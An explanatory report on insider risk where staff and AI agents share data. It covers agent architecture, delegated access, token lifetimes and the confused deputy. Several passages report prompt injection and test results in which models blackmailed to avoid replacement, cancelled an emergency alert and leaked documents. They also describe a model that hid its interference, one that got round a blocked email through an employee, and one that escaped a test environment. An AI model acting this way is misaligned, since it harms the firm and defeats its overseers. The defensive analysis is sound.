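# Insider risk and data loss where staff and AI agents share sensitive data

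## Insiders, data loss and AI agents: the basic terms

Insider risk is the chance that authorised access to an organisation's systems or data leads to harm, whether by mistake, by malice or because an outsider has taken control of that access. Security specialists have mostly treated it as a problem about people, such as a clerk who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong address or an engineer who takes designs to a competitor. Many organisations now also give access to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a program that takes in and produces text) connected to tools. It plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no approval of each step. Agents search mailboxes, open documents, look up customer records and send messages on behalf of employees, so a customer list can reach the wrong person without any employee sending it.

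Large companies have adopted agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures are probably high for business as a whole, because over a third of respondents came from billion-dollar companies. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey in which only 17% to 20% of American businesses were using AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026.

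### Insider, insider threat, insider risk

In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access" to an organisation's resources, or who has knowledge of them. Those resources include buildings, equipment and staff as well as data. The definition therefore covers former employees, as well as people who may never log in to anything, such as a supplier who knows the firm's costs. An insider threat is the potential for an insider to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation, intentionally or not.

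The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, which has collected insider cases since 2001, defines insider threat in much the same way but ties it to "critical assets" and leaves out mere knowledge. Its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines a threat as something that could happen and insider risk as its impact and likelihood. An organisation can express both in numbers or on a scale from low to high. If a misdirected customer list would cost a firm $100,000 and the firm expects one such accident in twenty years, multiplying impact by likelihood gives a risk of $5,000 a year. Earlier editions of the guide had "insider threats" in the title. The change to "risk" reflects the view of Gardner and colleagues that no budget will prevent every incident, so an organisation has to decide which losses it can accept.

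Security companies usually classify insiders as careless, malicious or compromised. A careless insider means no harm. CISA divides this group into negligent people, who know the policy and ignore it, and people who have an accident, such as mistyping an email address. A malicious insider acts for gain or out of a grievance, sometimes with an outsider. A compromised insider is someone whose account an outsider controls, perhaps with a stolen password, and who may have done nothing wrong. CISA has no separate type for compromised insiders; it lists clicking on a link in a fraudulent email among the accidents.

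Carelessness seems to be the most common of these causes, though the evidence is weak. Proofpoint, which sells email and data security software, commissioned a survey of 1,000 security professionals in ten countries. According to Proofpoint's *Gen AI Adoption, Data Growth, and Insider Risks Are Converging*, 58% attributed their organisation's most significant data losses to careless employees or contractors, 42% to compromised users and 32% to malicious insiders. The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently name several causes, and their answers were opinions about who was to blame. The facts are better established in CERT's collection of more than 3,000 incidents, which holds cases where a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. But employees who attach the wrong file seldom end up in court, so the collection underrepresents careless mistakes.

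Both official definitions refer to people. CISA has since updated its insider threat guide. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive, which treats AI as a person's tool. Some in the industry want a broader definition, though this is disputed. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software company SailPoint, argues in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that insiders now include machine accounts and AI agents.

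### Disclosure, destruction and breach

"Data loss" can mean disclosure, where sensitive data reaches someone who should not have it while the original stays where it was, or destruction, where the organisation no longer has the data. CISA describes insider harm as damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Disclosure damages confidentiality, and destruction damages availability. A wrong change to a record damages its integrity and resembles destruction, since the correct value may be gone.

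CISA's examples of accidents include a disclosure, in which someone mistypes an address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor. As an example of destruction by an agent, Proofpoint's *Securing the Agentic Workspace* (2026) cites a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit allegedly deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Disclosure and destruction need largely different remedies, because a good backup can undo a deletion but can't retrieve a document from a competitor's inbox.

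Exfiltration, the deliberate removal of data from an organisation without permission, is a form of disclosure. Despite its name, data loss prevention (DLP) software mainly addresses disclosure. It recognises sensitive data and blocks or reports its movement through monitored channels. Insider-risk management focuses on people rather than data, using software and procedures to look for risky behaviour by those with authorised access.

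A breach by outsiders differs from insider harm in how the person reaches the data. Someone who gets in through a flaw in a web server has no authorised access, but once in can copy the data, wipe it or do both. A compromised insider is harder to classify, because the attacker is an outsider using an insider's genuine access. This usually counts as insider risk because the organisation's records show an ordinary login by an ordinary user.

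### The "agentic workspace"

Staff and AI agents that use the same mail, files, databases and applications share a workspace. The security industry often calls this the "agentic workspace", a term that Proofpoint did much to popularize there. Proofpoint (2025) used it when launching a set of products at its Nashville conference on 23 September 2025, and again that November when it published the survey above. Proofpoint probably did not coin the term. *A Day in the Life of an Underwriter with Agentic Workspace*, an undated page that seems to be older, uses it for a team of agents that processes loan applications. The page is from Newgen, which sells workflow software to banks.

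Proofpoint has a commercial interest in how people see this workspace. The products it launched with the phrase included a filter for emails that carry hidden instructions to AI assistants, and a gateway that monitors agents and blocks or redacts sensitive data before they share it. In its 2026 white paper, the company asserts that "human risk is directly mirrored by AI risk" and ends by offering a free demonstration. This doesn't make the company wrong, but some of its claims go further than its data support. In the November release, it describes AI as "a new class of insider risk rivaling human error", but the figure it gives for agents is that 32% of organisations regard agents' unsupervised access to data as a critical threat. That figure measures concern rather than incidents, and the same respondents most often blamed their actual losses on careless people.

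### The parts of an agent

Tarn Supplies, an invented firm, sells kitchen equipment to hotels and restaurants and employs 500 people, 40 of them account managers. One of these, Ruth, looks after 60 of the firm's 12,000 customers. Her AI agent can read her mailbox of 30,000 messages, the 50,000 files her login opens in the document store, and all 12,000 records in the customer database, which she can open because nobody ever restricted her access. The agent can also send email from her address without her approval. This is called delegated access, meaning access an agent has because a person or organisation has let it act for them. Tarn has set up the same kind of agent for each of the other 39 account managers.

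Ruth's agent is built around a model, which cannot open a mailbox or send anything by itself. The model usually runs on its supplier's servers. Surrounding software sends text to the model and reads the output. If the output is a request for an action, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. The actions the agent can take, such as "search mail" or "send mail", are its tools, and the programs that link those tools to particular systems are connectors.

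The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time. It consists of standing instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever the tools have returned. The model usually keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding software resends all of this text each time. Some agents also have memory, which consists of notes that the software stores after one conversation and adds to the context window in a later one.

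Connectors once needed custom code for each pairing of an AI product with a business system. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common standard for connecting AI applications with external systems. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's developer kits at more than 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year. Automated systems download the same kits repeatedly, so the figure is evidence of wide use among developers but not a count of the firms that depend on the protocol.

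The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of program. The host is the application that Ruth uses; it coordinates the model, handles her permissions and enforces security policy. A server is a connector to one system, such as the customer database. The host creates a client for each server, and the client sits between the two. The Model Context Protocol overview explains that some servers run on the user's own machine and others on a company's remote platform. Two connectors that look alike on Ruth's screen may therefore differ in whether they send her data out of the building.

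The host keeps the full conversation history and is supposed to give each server only the context it needs, so a server should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers. At Tarn, the database connector therefore has no general view of Ruth's mail. But a server receives whatever the model writes into a request, and the model can write a paragraph of Ruth's mail into a database search unless the host stops it. The host has to bring the information together, because the model can combine a price from an email with an order history only if both are in its context window.

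### One request, copy by copy

Suppose Ruth tells her agent to email the Bellwether Hotel the renewal price they agreed, with a summary of last year's orders.

1. The host saves her request in its conversation record and sends it to the model's supplier, along with the standing instructions, the list of tools and any stored notes about Bellwether. The request now exists in two places outside Ruth's head.
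2. The model's output is a mail search for "Bellwether renewal". The host passes it to the mail connector, which receives a copy of the search words and returns twelve messages. Copies of those messages enter the host's record and go to the supplier with the next call to the model.
3. A search of the document store brings back the draft contract and a spreadsheet of prices. The spreadsheet covers every hotel Tarn supplies, because that is how somebody once set it up. Copies of both files follow the same path as the mail.
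4. The database connector returns Bellwether's record. Ruth's request needed only the orders, but the record also holds the hotel's credit limit and a colleague's remark about late payment, and the host and the supplier receive copies of these too.
5. The model writes the email, and the host hands it to the mail connector. One copy lands in Ruth's sent folder and another in the hotel's inbox. Only the hotel's copy was meant for a reader outside Tarn.
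6. The host tells Ruth that the message has gone, and stores a note in memory that Bellwether renewed at an 8% discount. If Tarn keeps an activity log, it gains an entry for each tool call and, depending on the settings, the data that came back.

Sending this email of perhaps a hundred words therefore takes five calls to the model, one for the original request and one after each of the four tool results, including the confirmation that the email was sent. The host sends the accumulated text with every call, so the three retrievals lead to nine transmissions: the twelve messages are sent to the supplier four times, the two files three times and the customer record twice.

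None of these copies is a data loss as long as only the right people can read it. Tarn may have a contract that obliges the supplier to delete the text promptly, and the host's record may be as well protected as the mailbox. But each copy has its own readers and deletion date, and Tarn has to know both. Step 5 is the riskiest, because the other hotels' prices and the remark about late payment are then in the same context window as a draft to a customer. The protocol's separation between servers does not keep that information out of the draft.

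Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads and that the agent treats as an instruction. The model receives Ruth's request and the twelve messages together as text, so a sentence a stranger wrote in one of the messages can influence the next tool call much as her own words would.

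## Is an AI agent an insider?

Whether to call an agent an insider would be a quarrel over words if nothing followed from it. But governments and companies have spent decades learning to manage insiders, and supporters of the wider definition hope to reuse what they learned. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, make the case in a memo aimed at the US government. Most of them work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their argument comes down to this:

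1. An insider is whatever has authorised access to an organisation's resources and can do harm with it, on purpose or not.
2. AI agents have such access and can do such harm.
3. So the methods that organisations developed for insiders should apply to agents.

The second step is hard to dispute. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on US military networks that hold classified data, and that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. Ruth's agent, with its 12,000 customer records, is a smaller example. The harm can come from a mistake, because the official definitions do not require intent.

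The first step is weaker. Most of the US rules that the memo reviews define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", which Pistillo and colleagues treat as a gap to close. But replacing "person" with "whatever" makes the definition too broad. Tarn's backup program can presumably read every file the firm owns, and a bug in it could delete them all, yet nobody runs an insider programme for backup software. An agent differs from the backup program because nobody wrote down in advance what it will do. An engineer can trace a faulty deletion by the backup program to a line of code, but the next action of Ruth's agent depends on a model that nobody can read in that way and on whatever text the agent has just retrieved. In this respect the agent resembles an employee, who also uses access in ways that the person granting it never specified.

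Even when both premises hold, the conclusion covers only some methods for managing insider risk. Limiting what an account can open, logging what it does and locking it in an emergency will work for any agent that uses an account. Background checks, the threat of dismissal and a manager's private talk with a troubled employee were designed for people. Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, which would mean that both groups of methods apply to agents, but the evidence is much stronger for the first group.

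### Careless, malicious and compromised agents

Each of the usual types of insider has a rough counterpart among AI agents. An agent that makes an error resembles a careless employee, an agent that pursues a goal nobody intended resembles a malicious employee, and an agent that acts on a prompt injection resembles a compromised employee.

An AI agent most closely resembles a careless insider. If Ruth's agent copies another hotel's discount into the email to the Bellwether, Tarn loses the same information as if Ruth had done it herself. But neither of CISA's two kinds of carelessness, negligence and accident, fits an agent well. It may have the policy in its context window and still produce the wrong email, without being hurried, tired or indifferent. A training course will not help, though rewriting its standing instructions might. Ruth is also less likely to catch the error, because she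 did not write the email. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, argues that the traditional insider model centres on intent even though most incidents involve no malice. If so, an agent's lack of intent matters less than it first seems.

AI agents resemble malicious insiders much less closely, because they don't want higher pay or resent a manager. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless calls the human analogy "precise". Its "agentic insider threat" is an agent that has learned a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals in training, like an employee who seems loyal and passes every audit. The survey adds that no test before deployment can reveal such an agent, but this is true only because it defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly under test. Plenty of agents have misbehaved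 in tests, as the experiments below show.

Concealment is more practical to look for, since malicious insiders usually hide what they do. Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and found that Claude took harmful actions while trying to complete exercises, but never tried to conceal the evidence. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Experts disagreed over whether to call the agent "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who rejected the word because the agent was doing what its operators had asked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepted it for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not for a model with malicious goals of its own. On either view,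 the agent caused serious harm without a malicious insider's motive.

Unlike ordinary account compromise, prompt injection does not require the attacker to steal anything. Someone who steals Ruth's password holds her account until Tarn locks it. Changing the password does not stop an instruction planted in an email, because the agent carries it out using its own legitimate access. The agent may then handle the next task correctly. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) put six openly available models through 944 test cases with planted instructions. Qwen 3.5 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, carried out the planted instruction in 34% of cases, a rate that would probably get an employee dismissed. The smaller OLMo 3 7B did so in 1%, though it also did badly on ordinary tasks, which partly explains the low figure.

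DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, concedes that agents "do not form grievance or intent" but counts them as insiders anyway, because organisations trust them, connect them to data and let them act. Its own scheme classifies the person and the agent together:

| | Agent malicious or manipulated | Agent neither malicious nor manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Person malicious** | Collusion: the agent speeds up the person's fraud or abuse | Adversarial use: the person exploits a normal agent |
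| **Person not malicious** | Compromised agent: the person relies on an agent that planted text has influenced | Misaligned normal use: broad permissions let a mistake spread |

DTEX's scheme suits a shared workspace better than CISA's types do, because most of what Ruth's agent does will start with something Ruth asked for. But the scheme has no suitable category for an agent that acts against an honest user when nobody has tampered with it. DTEX would have to classify that case as a compromise, although none occurred, or as an ordinary mistake.

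### Blackmail and leaks in simulated companies

The best-known evidence that agents can behave this way comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment". *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes how the researchers placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in fictional situations. In the most famous of these, a model with access to a company's internal email learns that the company is about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision is having an affair. The model's only real options are to accept replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

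Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Another scenario, closer to the usual concerns of insider-risk teams, tested whether a model would leak confidential documents. In the most extreme scenario, a model could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert. Most of the models canceled the alert when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the executive's plans.

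These percentages don't estimate how often an agent at a firm like Tarn would act this way. The researchers wrote that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and they called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived". Few mailboxes contain both evidence of an affair and a plan to retire the mail agent. The experiments do establish that models from several developers could use their access against the people who had granted it, with no attacker involved.

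Newer models' results vary widely by developer. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, meaning it never blackmails. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, explain why a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on imitations of the test, almost never blackmailed in it but misbehaved in unfamiliar settings far more often than later models. The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the test, and the rate of harmful behaviour across three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values brought the rate down to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users about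 their own ethical dilemmas, did equally well and seemed to carry over better to unfamiliar situations.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing the internal signs of this recognition in Sonnet 4.5 raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7%.

Lasnier and colleagues reran the 2025 scenarios on their six models. They mainly studied the effect of altering how far a model trusts other parties, but they also tested the unaltered models, running each variant 25 times. Qwen 3.5 27B blackmailed in 76% of runs in each of three variants. Two Llama models from Meta and two OLMo models never did so in those variants. The smaller Qwen 3.5 9B blackmailed in between 0% and 8% of runs across four variants, but it took harmful actions in an average of 21% of runs across all twelve. Its average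 for the other eight was therefore about 30%, and those eight must include all the tests of leaking documents and cancelling the alert. A low blackmail rate is thus weak evidence about whether a model will leak, and a firm choosing a model needs results for the specific harm it fears.

The best recent figures for leaks come from Lynch and colleagues, who built new scenarios. In one, an agent at a fictional AI company finds evidence that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. The agent raises the matter internally, and the leadership tells it to drop the issue. This gives the agent an unusually good reason to leak. The researchers ran 13 models 20 times each and counted a run as a leak only if the model itself sent, posted or submitted confidential information outside the company without permission. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in 3 of its 20 runs, six other models did it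 once each, and the remaining six never did, for a total of 9 leaks in 260 runs.

The count leaves out leaks that pass through a person. In one run, the company's systems blocked an email from Claude Opus 4.5 to outside auditors. The agent then gave its evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies, so the information still got out. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would bring out bad behaviour and adjusted them against particular models, so their figures can't be used to rank models or predict how often it would occur in ordinary offices.

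In 2025, Francesca Gomez tested measures from insider-risk practice in the original blackmail scenario, and blackmail became much rarer. The most important measure was an escalation channel, which let the agent report a conflict and get a pause and an independent review. This result is the most direct support for the third step of the insider argument, though the channel also gave the agents an acceptable way out of a test designed to have none. A real firm can offer such a channel fairly cheaply, but it may not always be enough. In the leak scenario, agents could escalate and leaders responded, yet a few runs still ended in a leak.

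### Nadella's case for controls outside the model

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, supported the insider argument in an essay on X. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI responded to the essay.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that companies should treat models as insider risks because anything capable, with access to important systems, can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He does not assume malice, so his argument avoids most of the problems with comparing models to malicious insiders. He also sets aside the problem of giving models the right goals. Engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to particular code, but nobody can trace what a model does to particular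 training data or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Companies nevertheless give models their most sensitive data and let them take important actions. Companies remain responsible for those actions whatever a supplier assures them, so Nadella wants them to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Businesses already know how to manage powerful insiders by establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries.

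Nadella also insists that models show their reasoning in readable text. He admits this is not enough, because nobody can yet guarantee that the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Companies can use models to check one another, but one opaque system may then be monitoring another. He concludes that controls on what a model can access and do must be outside the model. He traces this idea to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

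At Tarn, a rule in the mail connector that rejects messages with the price spreadsheet attached would meet this demand, provided the agent could not edit the rule. A standing instruction never to send out price lists would not be enough, because the model might follow a planted instruction instead.

The essay sets out seven principles:

1. Model diversity. No important outcome should depend on a single model, and no model should verify its own work.
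2. Observe everything. Every meaningful action must leave a record that people can read and nobody can tamper with.
3. Verifiability. Companies should keep testing the whole system, including how it copes with failures, attacks, unusual cases and changes.
4. Independent controls. Each organisation should be able to decide for itself what a model can access and do.
5. Independent auditability. No single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence for judging that behaviour.
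6. Containment. Companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised, and an authorised person should always be able to pause it or shut it down mid-task, as with an emergency brake.
7. Incident disclosure. After a failure, companies should promptly tell the people affected, and share with the industry what went wrong and which controls failed.

Microsoft sells such controls, including products that manage identities, permissions and activity logs, and it released more of them for agents that same month. The principle of model diversity also suits Microsoft, because it offers customers models from several developers. These commercial interests are a good reason to check Nadella's advice against other sources, but not to reject it. The rule about tampering is decades older than Microsoft's AI business, and prompt disclosure of incidents could embarrass Microsoft as easily as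 anyone else.

A more serious weakness is that the essay offers no evidence on how well the principles work, what they cost or which should come first. A firm of 500 people is unlikely to run a second model over every important task. The emergency brake would help most with long jobs, such as an agent deleting records throughout a database. It would do little about the email to the Bellwether, which leaves in a moment and can't be recalled. Controls around the model also don't cover its influence on people, as the junior employee's post showed.

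### Deterrence, copies and blame

Much of what restrains an employee does not restrain an agent. Ruth has a salary, a reputation and a future reference to protect, and a court could punish her for theft, but an agent has nothing comparable to lose. In the 2025 experiments, the closest equivalent to a threat of dismissal was the news that the company would replace the model, and that news was part of the set-up that produced blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in science fiction might. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. If they are right, the agent had no grievance for an investigator to find.

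Developers can retrain a model, which gives them a substitute for deterrence that no employer has. As a counterpart to vetting, Pistillo and colleagues recommend hostile testing of a model in the setting where it will work, followed by continuous monitoring and controls to limit the damage from anything that gets past both, but they do not test these measures. In one way an agent is easier to vet than a job applicant, because Tarn could put it through the same awkward situation a thousand times before giving it a mailbox. However, a model can recognise a test, and the rise in Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate suggests that this sometimes affects how it behaves.

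Employees are also separate people, whereas Tarn's forty account managers have forty agents built on the same model. Suppose each manager independently has a 5% chance of mishandling a certain kind of request. On average, two will mishandle it, and there is about a 13% chance that none will. Now suppose instead there is a 5% chance that a fault in the model makes every agent mishandle the request. The average is still two, but Tarn has a 95% chance of no incident and a 5% chance of forty at once. If every incident has the same impact, multiplying impact by likelihood gives the same figure in both cases, so a risk register could easily fail to show the difference.

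Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in a project it had objected to in 19 of 20 runs, and hid the interference in 11 of them. Forty agents this consistent would nearly all make the same mistake. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was less consistent in a scenario where a company founder tries to cover up a suspicious payment. It altered company records for the founder in 13 of 20 runs, but in other runs it refused to help or secretly warned investors. One advantage of shared faults is that a single correction can fix all forty agents, though a bad update from the supplier can damage them all just as quickly.

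The word "insider" may also obscure who is responsible for the damage. A firm can dismiss or sue an employee, and a court can convict one, but if only the agent is blamed, nobody pays. Nadella guards against this by insisting that companies remain responsible for what AI does on their behalf. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) interprets this position less generously, as putting the cost and liability on buyers. That criticism has some merit, because buyers can't control everything that goes wrong. Tarn chose to leave all 12,000 customer records open to Ruth, and therefore to her agent, which lends some support to the view that agents only inherit existing risk. But it did not choose a model that follows instructions in a stranger's email, and although it can limit what such a model reaches, only the developer can retrain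 it.

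## Whose permissions an agent uses

Ruth's agent can read all 12,000 customer records because it works through her login. Tarn could instead have given it a service account that many people share, or an identity of its own. The choice affects how much data a mistake or a planted instruction can reach, and whether the agent can show people data they could not open themselves.

### Acting as the user, through a shared account or as itself

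An agent that acts with its user's rights can open only what the user can open. Microsoft calls this "delegated access". *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of Alice, who uses an application to open a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage. OneDrive checks whether the application has permission to read files for Alice and whether Alice may open this file. If the file is in a colleague's private storage, OneDrive denies access, however broad the application's permission. Delegated access requires a signed-in user, so Microsoft considers it a poor choice for most automated jobs.

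OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that one employee builds and shares with colleagues. For each connected application, the builder chooses whether people use their own accounts or the agent uses one shared connection. Only the shared connection works in the chat program Slack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack cannot pause the agent's run while each person signs in. Everyone who can message the agent in a Slack channel therefore has the same access through it. For the shared connection, OpenAI recommends a service account with little access, meaning a login that software uses and that belongs to no particular person. A builder who connects a personal account instead may let colleagues read data and take actions "as the creator".

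An agent with its own identity has an account that belongs to it alone. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* describes a scheme in which an agent has no password but can appear in the company directory and organisation chart, and can have its own mailbox and file storage. Microsoft suggests this scheme for scheduled tasks and for sending mail from the agent's own address. According to Petri's *AI Agents vs. Identity*, new agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio get such an identity automatically, while some older ones still use an ordinary application account.

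Giving an agent its own identity makes it easier to restrict or switch off that agent without disturbing the others, but it doesn't by itself limit the agent's access. An administrator can still give it every file in the firm. In Microsoft's system, an agent can also use its own identity for one job and act on a user's behalf, with that user's rights, for the next.

### The "on behalf of" exchange

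OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for people without knowing their passwords. The program presents a token, a piece of data from the sign-in service that shows what access it has. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* sets out how an agent obtains one. The sign-in service is Entra ID, and each agent belongs to a "blueprint", a parent registration that can pass permissions down to it. If Tarn used this system, a search of Ruth's mail would work as follows:

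1. Ruth signs in to the application where she uses the agent. Entra ID gives the application a user token, which shows that Ruth has signed in. Only the blueprint can use this token, so it does not open her mailbox.
2. The application passes the user token to the blueprint.
3. The blueprint presents its own credential to Entra ID and names Ruth's agent. It receives an exchange token, which identifies the agent but opens no data.
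4. The agent sends both tokens to Entra ID and asks for a particular kind of access, or scope, to a particular system. Here it asks to read mail.
5. Entra ID checks that the user token was meant for this blueprint, and that the exchange token belongs to the same blueprint and to this agent. It then issues a resource token, which permits the agent to read mail for Ruth.
6. The agent presents the resource token to the mail system, which returns the messages. To open the document store, the agent needs another resource token.

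Ruth may never see a request for permission. Agents in this system cannot ask users for consent, so an administrator approves the permissions on the blueprint and the agents inherit them. One approval could cover the agents of all forty account managers.

The user token and the resource token are both access tokens. By default, these last between 60 and 90 minutes, according to Microsoft's guide to token lifetimes. They can last up to 28 hours if both the application and the system it calls support continuous access evaluation. That feature cancels a token almost at once when an administrator disables the account or the user changes their password. The agent uses the exchange token only to request another token.

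An agent that works while Ruth is away also needs a refresh token, which it can trade for new resource tokens without her. In the general version of this exchange, Microsoft issues a refresh token only if the program requests offline access. The token expires after 90 days without use, and otherwise lasts until someone revokes it. An agent that compiles a sales report every Monday would keep the token active, so access that Ruth needed for one busy month could continue for years.

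Revoking a refresh token does not cancel the access tokens the agent already holds, according to CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens CM0077* (2025). If Ruth resigns at noon and Tarn revokes the refresh token immediately, a 90-minute access token issued at 11:55 a.m. still works until 1:25 p.m., unless continuous access evaluation blocks it sooner. Removing Ruth's access to a single folder should take effect sooner, because the document store checks her rights each time the agent requests a file.

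Other systems may follow a more general standard for exchanging tokens, *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), which distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the mail system cannot tell the agent from Ruth. Under delegation, the token typically names both of them, which helps anyone who later reads the logs. The standard does not closely link the new token to the old one, so cancelling the old token need not cancel the new one. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards still lack a consistent way to record who is acting for whom.

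### The confused deputy

When someone gets a program to do something they lack the authority to do themselves, the program is called a confused deputy. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells the "nearly true story" behind the name, which took place in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the notes. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes overwrote the billing data.

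Hardy explains that the compiler used the customer's authority to write the notes and its own to write the statistics, but had no way to specify which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved the problem. The directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code, it held other sensitive files, and some people had good reasons to send output there. Tymshare then let programs choose between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", references to a file that also carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had none for the billing file to give to the compiler.

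*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the idea of a confused deputy to agents. An agent is a confused deputy when it opens something that it is allowed to open but the person asking is not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to fetch the figures.

A shared account makes it easy for an agent to give staff data they aren't allowed to see. Suppose Tarn puts an agent in a Slack channel for all 500 employees and connects it to the personnel files so that it can answer questions about holiday allowances. The agent's service account needs access to every employee's file, because any employee might ask. If a warehouse worker asks what the sales director earns, the personnel system receives a valid request from an account with full access. The request doesn't show who asked,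 so the system has no basis for refusing it.

Unless Tarn has added another check, only the model can now prevent the disclosure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends a request. An agent without access can exploit this too, by asking an agent that has access. OpenAI lets builders restrict what an agent may ask an application to do, but these restrictions do not filter what the application returns. If a builder blocks email searches for the word "confidential", a permitted search could still return a message containing that word.

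An agent can also become a confused deputy when its user has every right to the data. For example, a stranger's email might tell Ruth's agent to send out a price list that Ruth is allowed to open but the stranger is not. The salary definition misses this case because it compares the agent's rights only with those of its user. *DelegateGuard* (2026) uses a wider definition, in which someone gets an agent to use its user's authority for another party or another purpose. The "on behalf of" exchange gives no protection in such cases because every token is valid.

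### User, agent and task

Ideally, an agent could open only what its user may open, what the agent itself may open, and what the task requires:

**effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's needs**

The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". The first two terms are already standard in Microsoft's products. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines a program's effective permission as what both the user and the program may do. The third term applies the principle of least privilege to each task.

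Dev works in Tarn's accounts office and can open 12,000 files with his login. His agent's connectors cover 3,000 of them, all in the finance folders. He asks the agent to add up last quarter's delivery charges, which requires reading 40 invoices. Under the full rule, the agent can open only those 40 files. Leo works in the warehouse and cannot open any of the finance files, so if he sends the same request to the same agent, it should open nothing.

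| Terms applied | Files the agent can open for Dev | Files the agent can open for Leo |
|---|---:|---:|
| User, agent and task | 40 | 0 |
| User and agent | 3,000 | 0 |
| Agent and task | 40 | 40 |
| Agent only | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Without the task term, Dev's agent can open 75 times as many files as it needs, and a mistake or a planted instruction can expose any of them. The "on behalf of" exchange usually leaves an agent in this position, because a scope such as "read files" does not distinguish the 40 invoices from the rest. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, found a similar gap in three widely used toolkits for building agents. All three control which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether each use of a tool is authorised. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, likewise distinguish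 between holding a valid token and having authority for a specific request.

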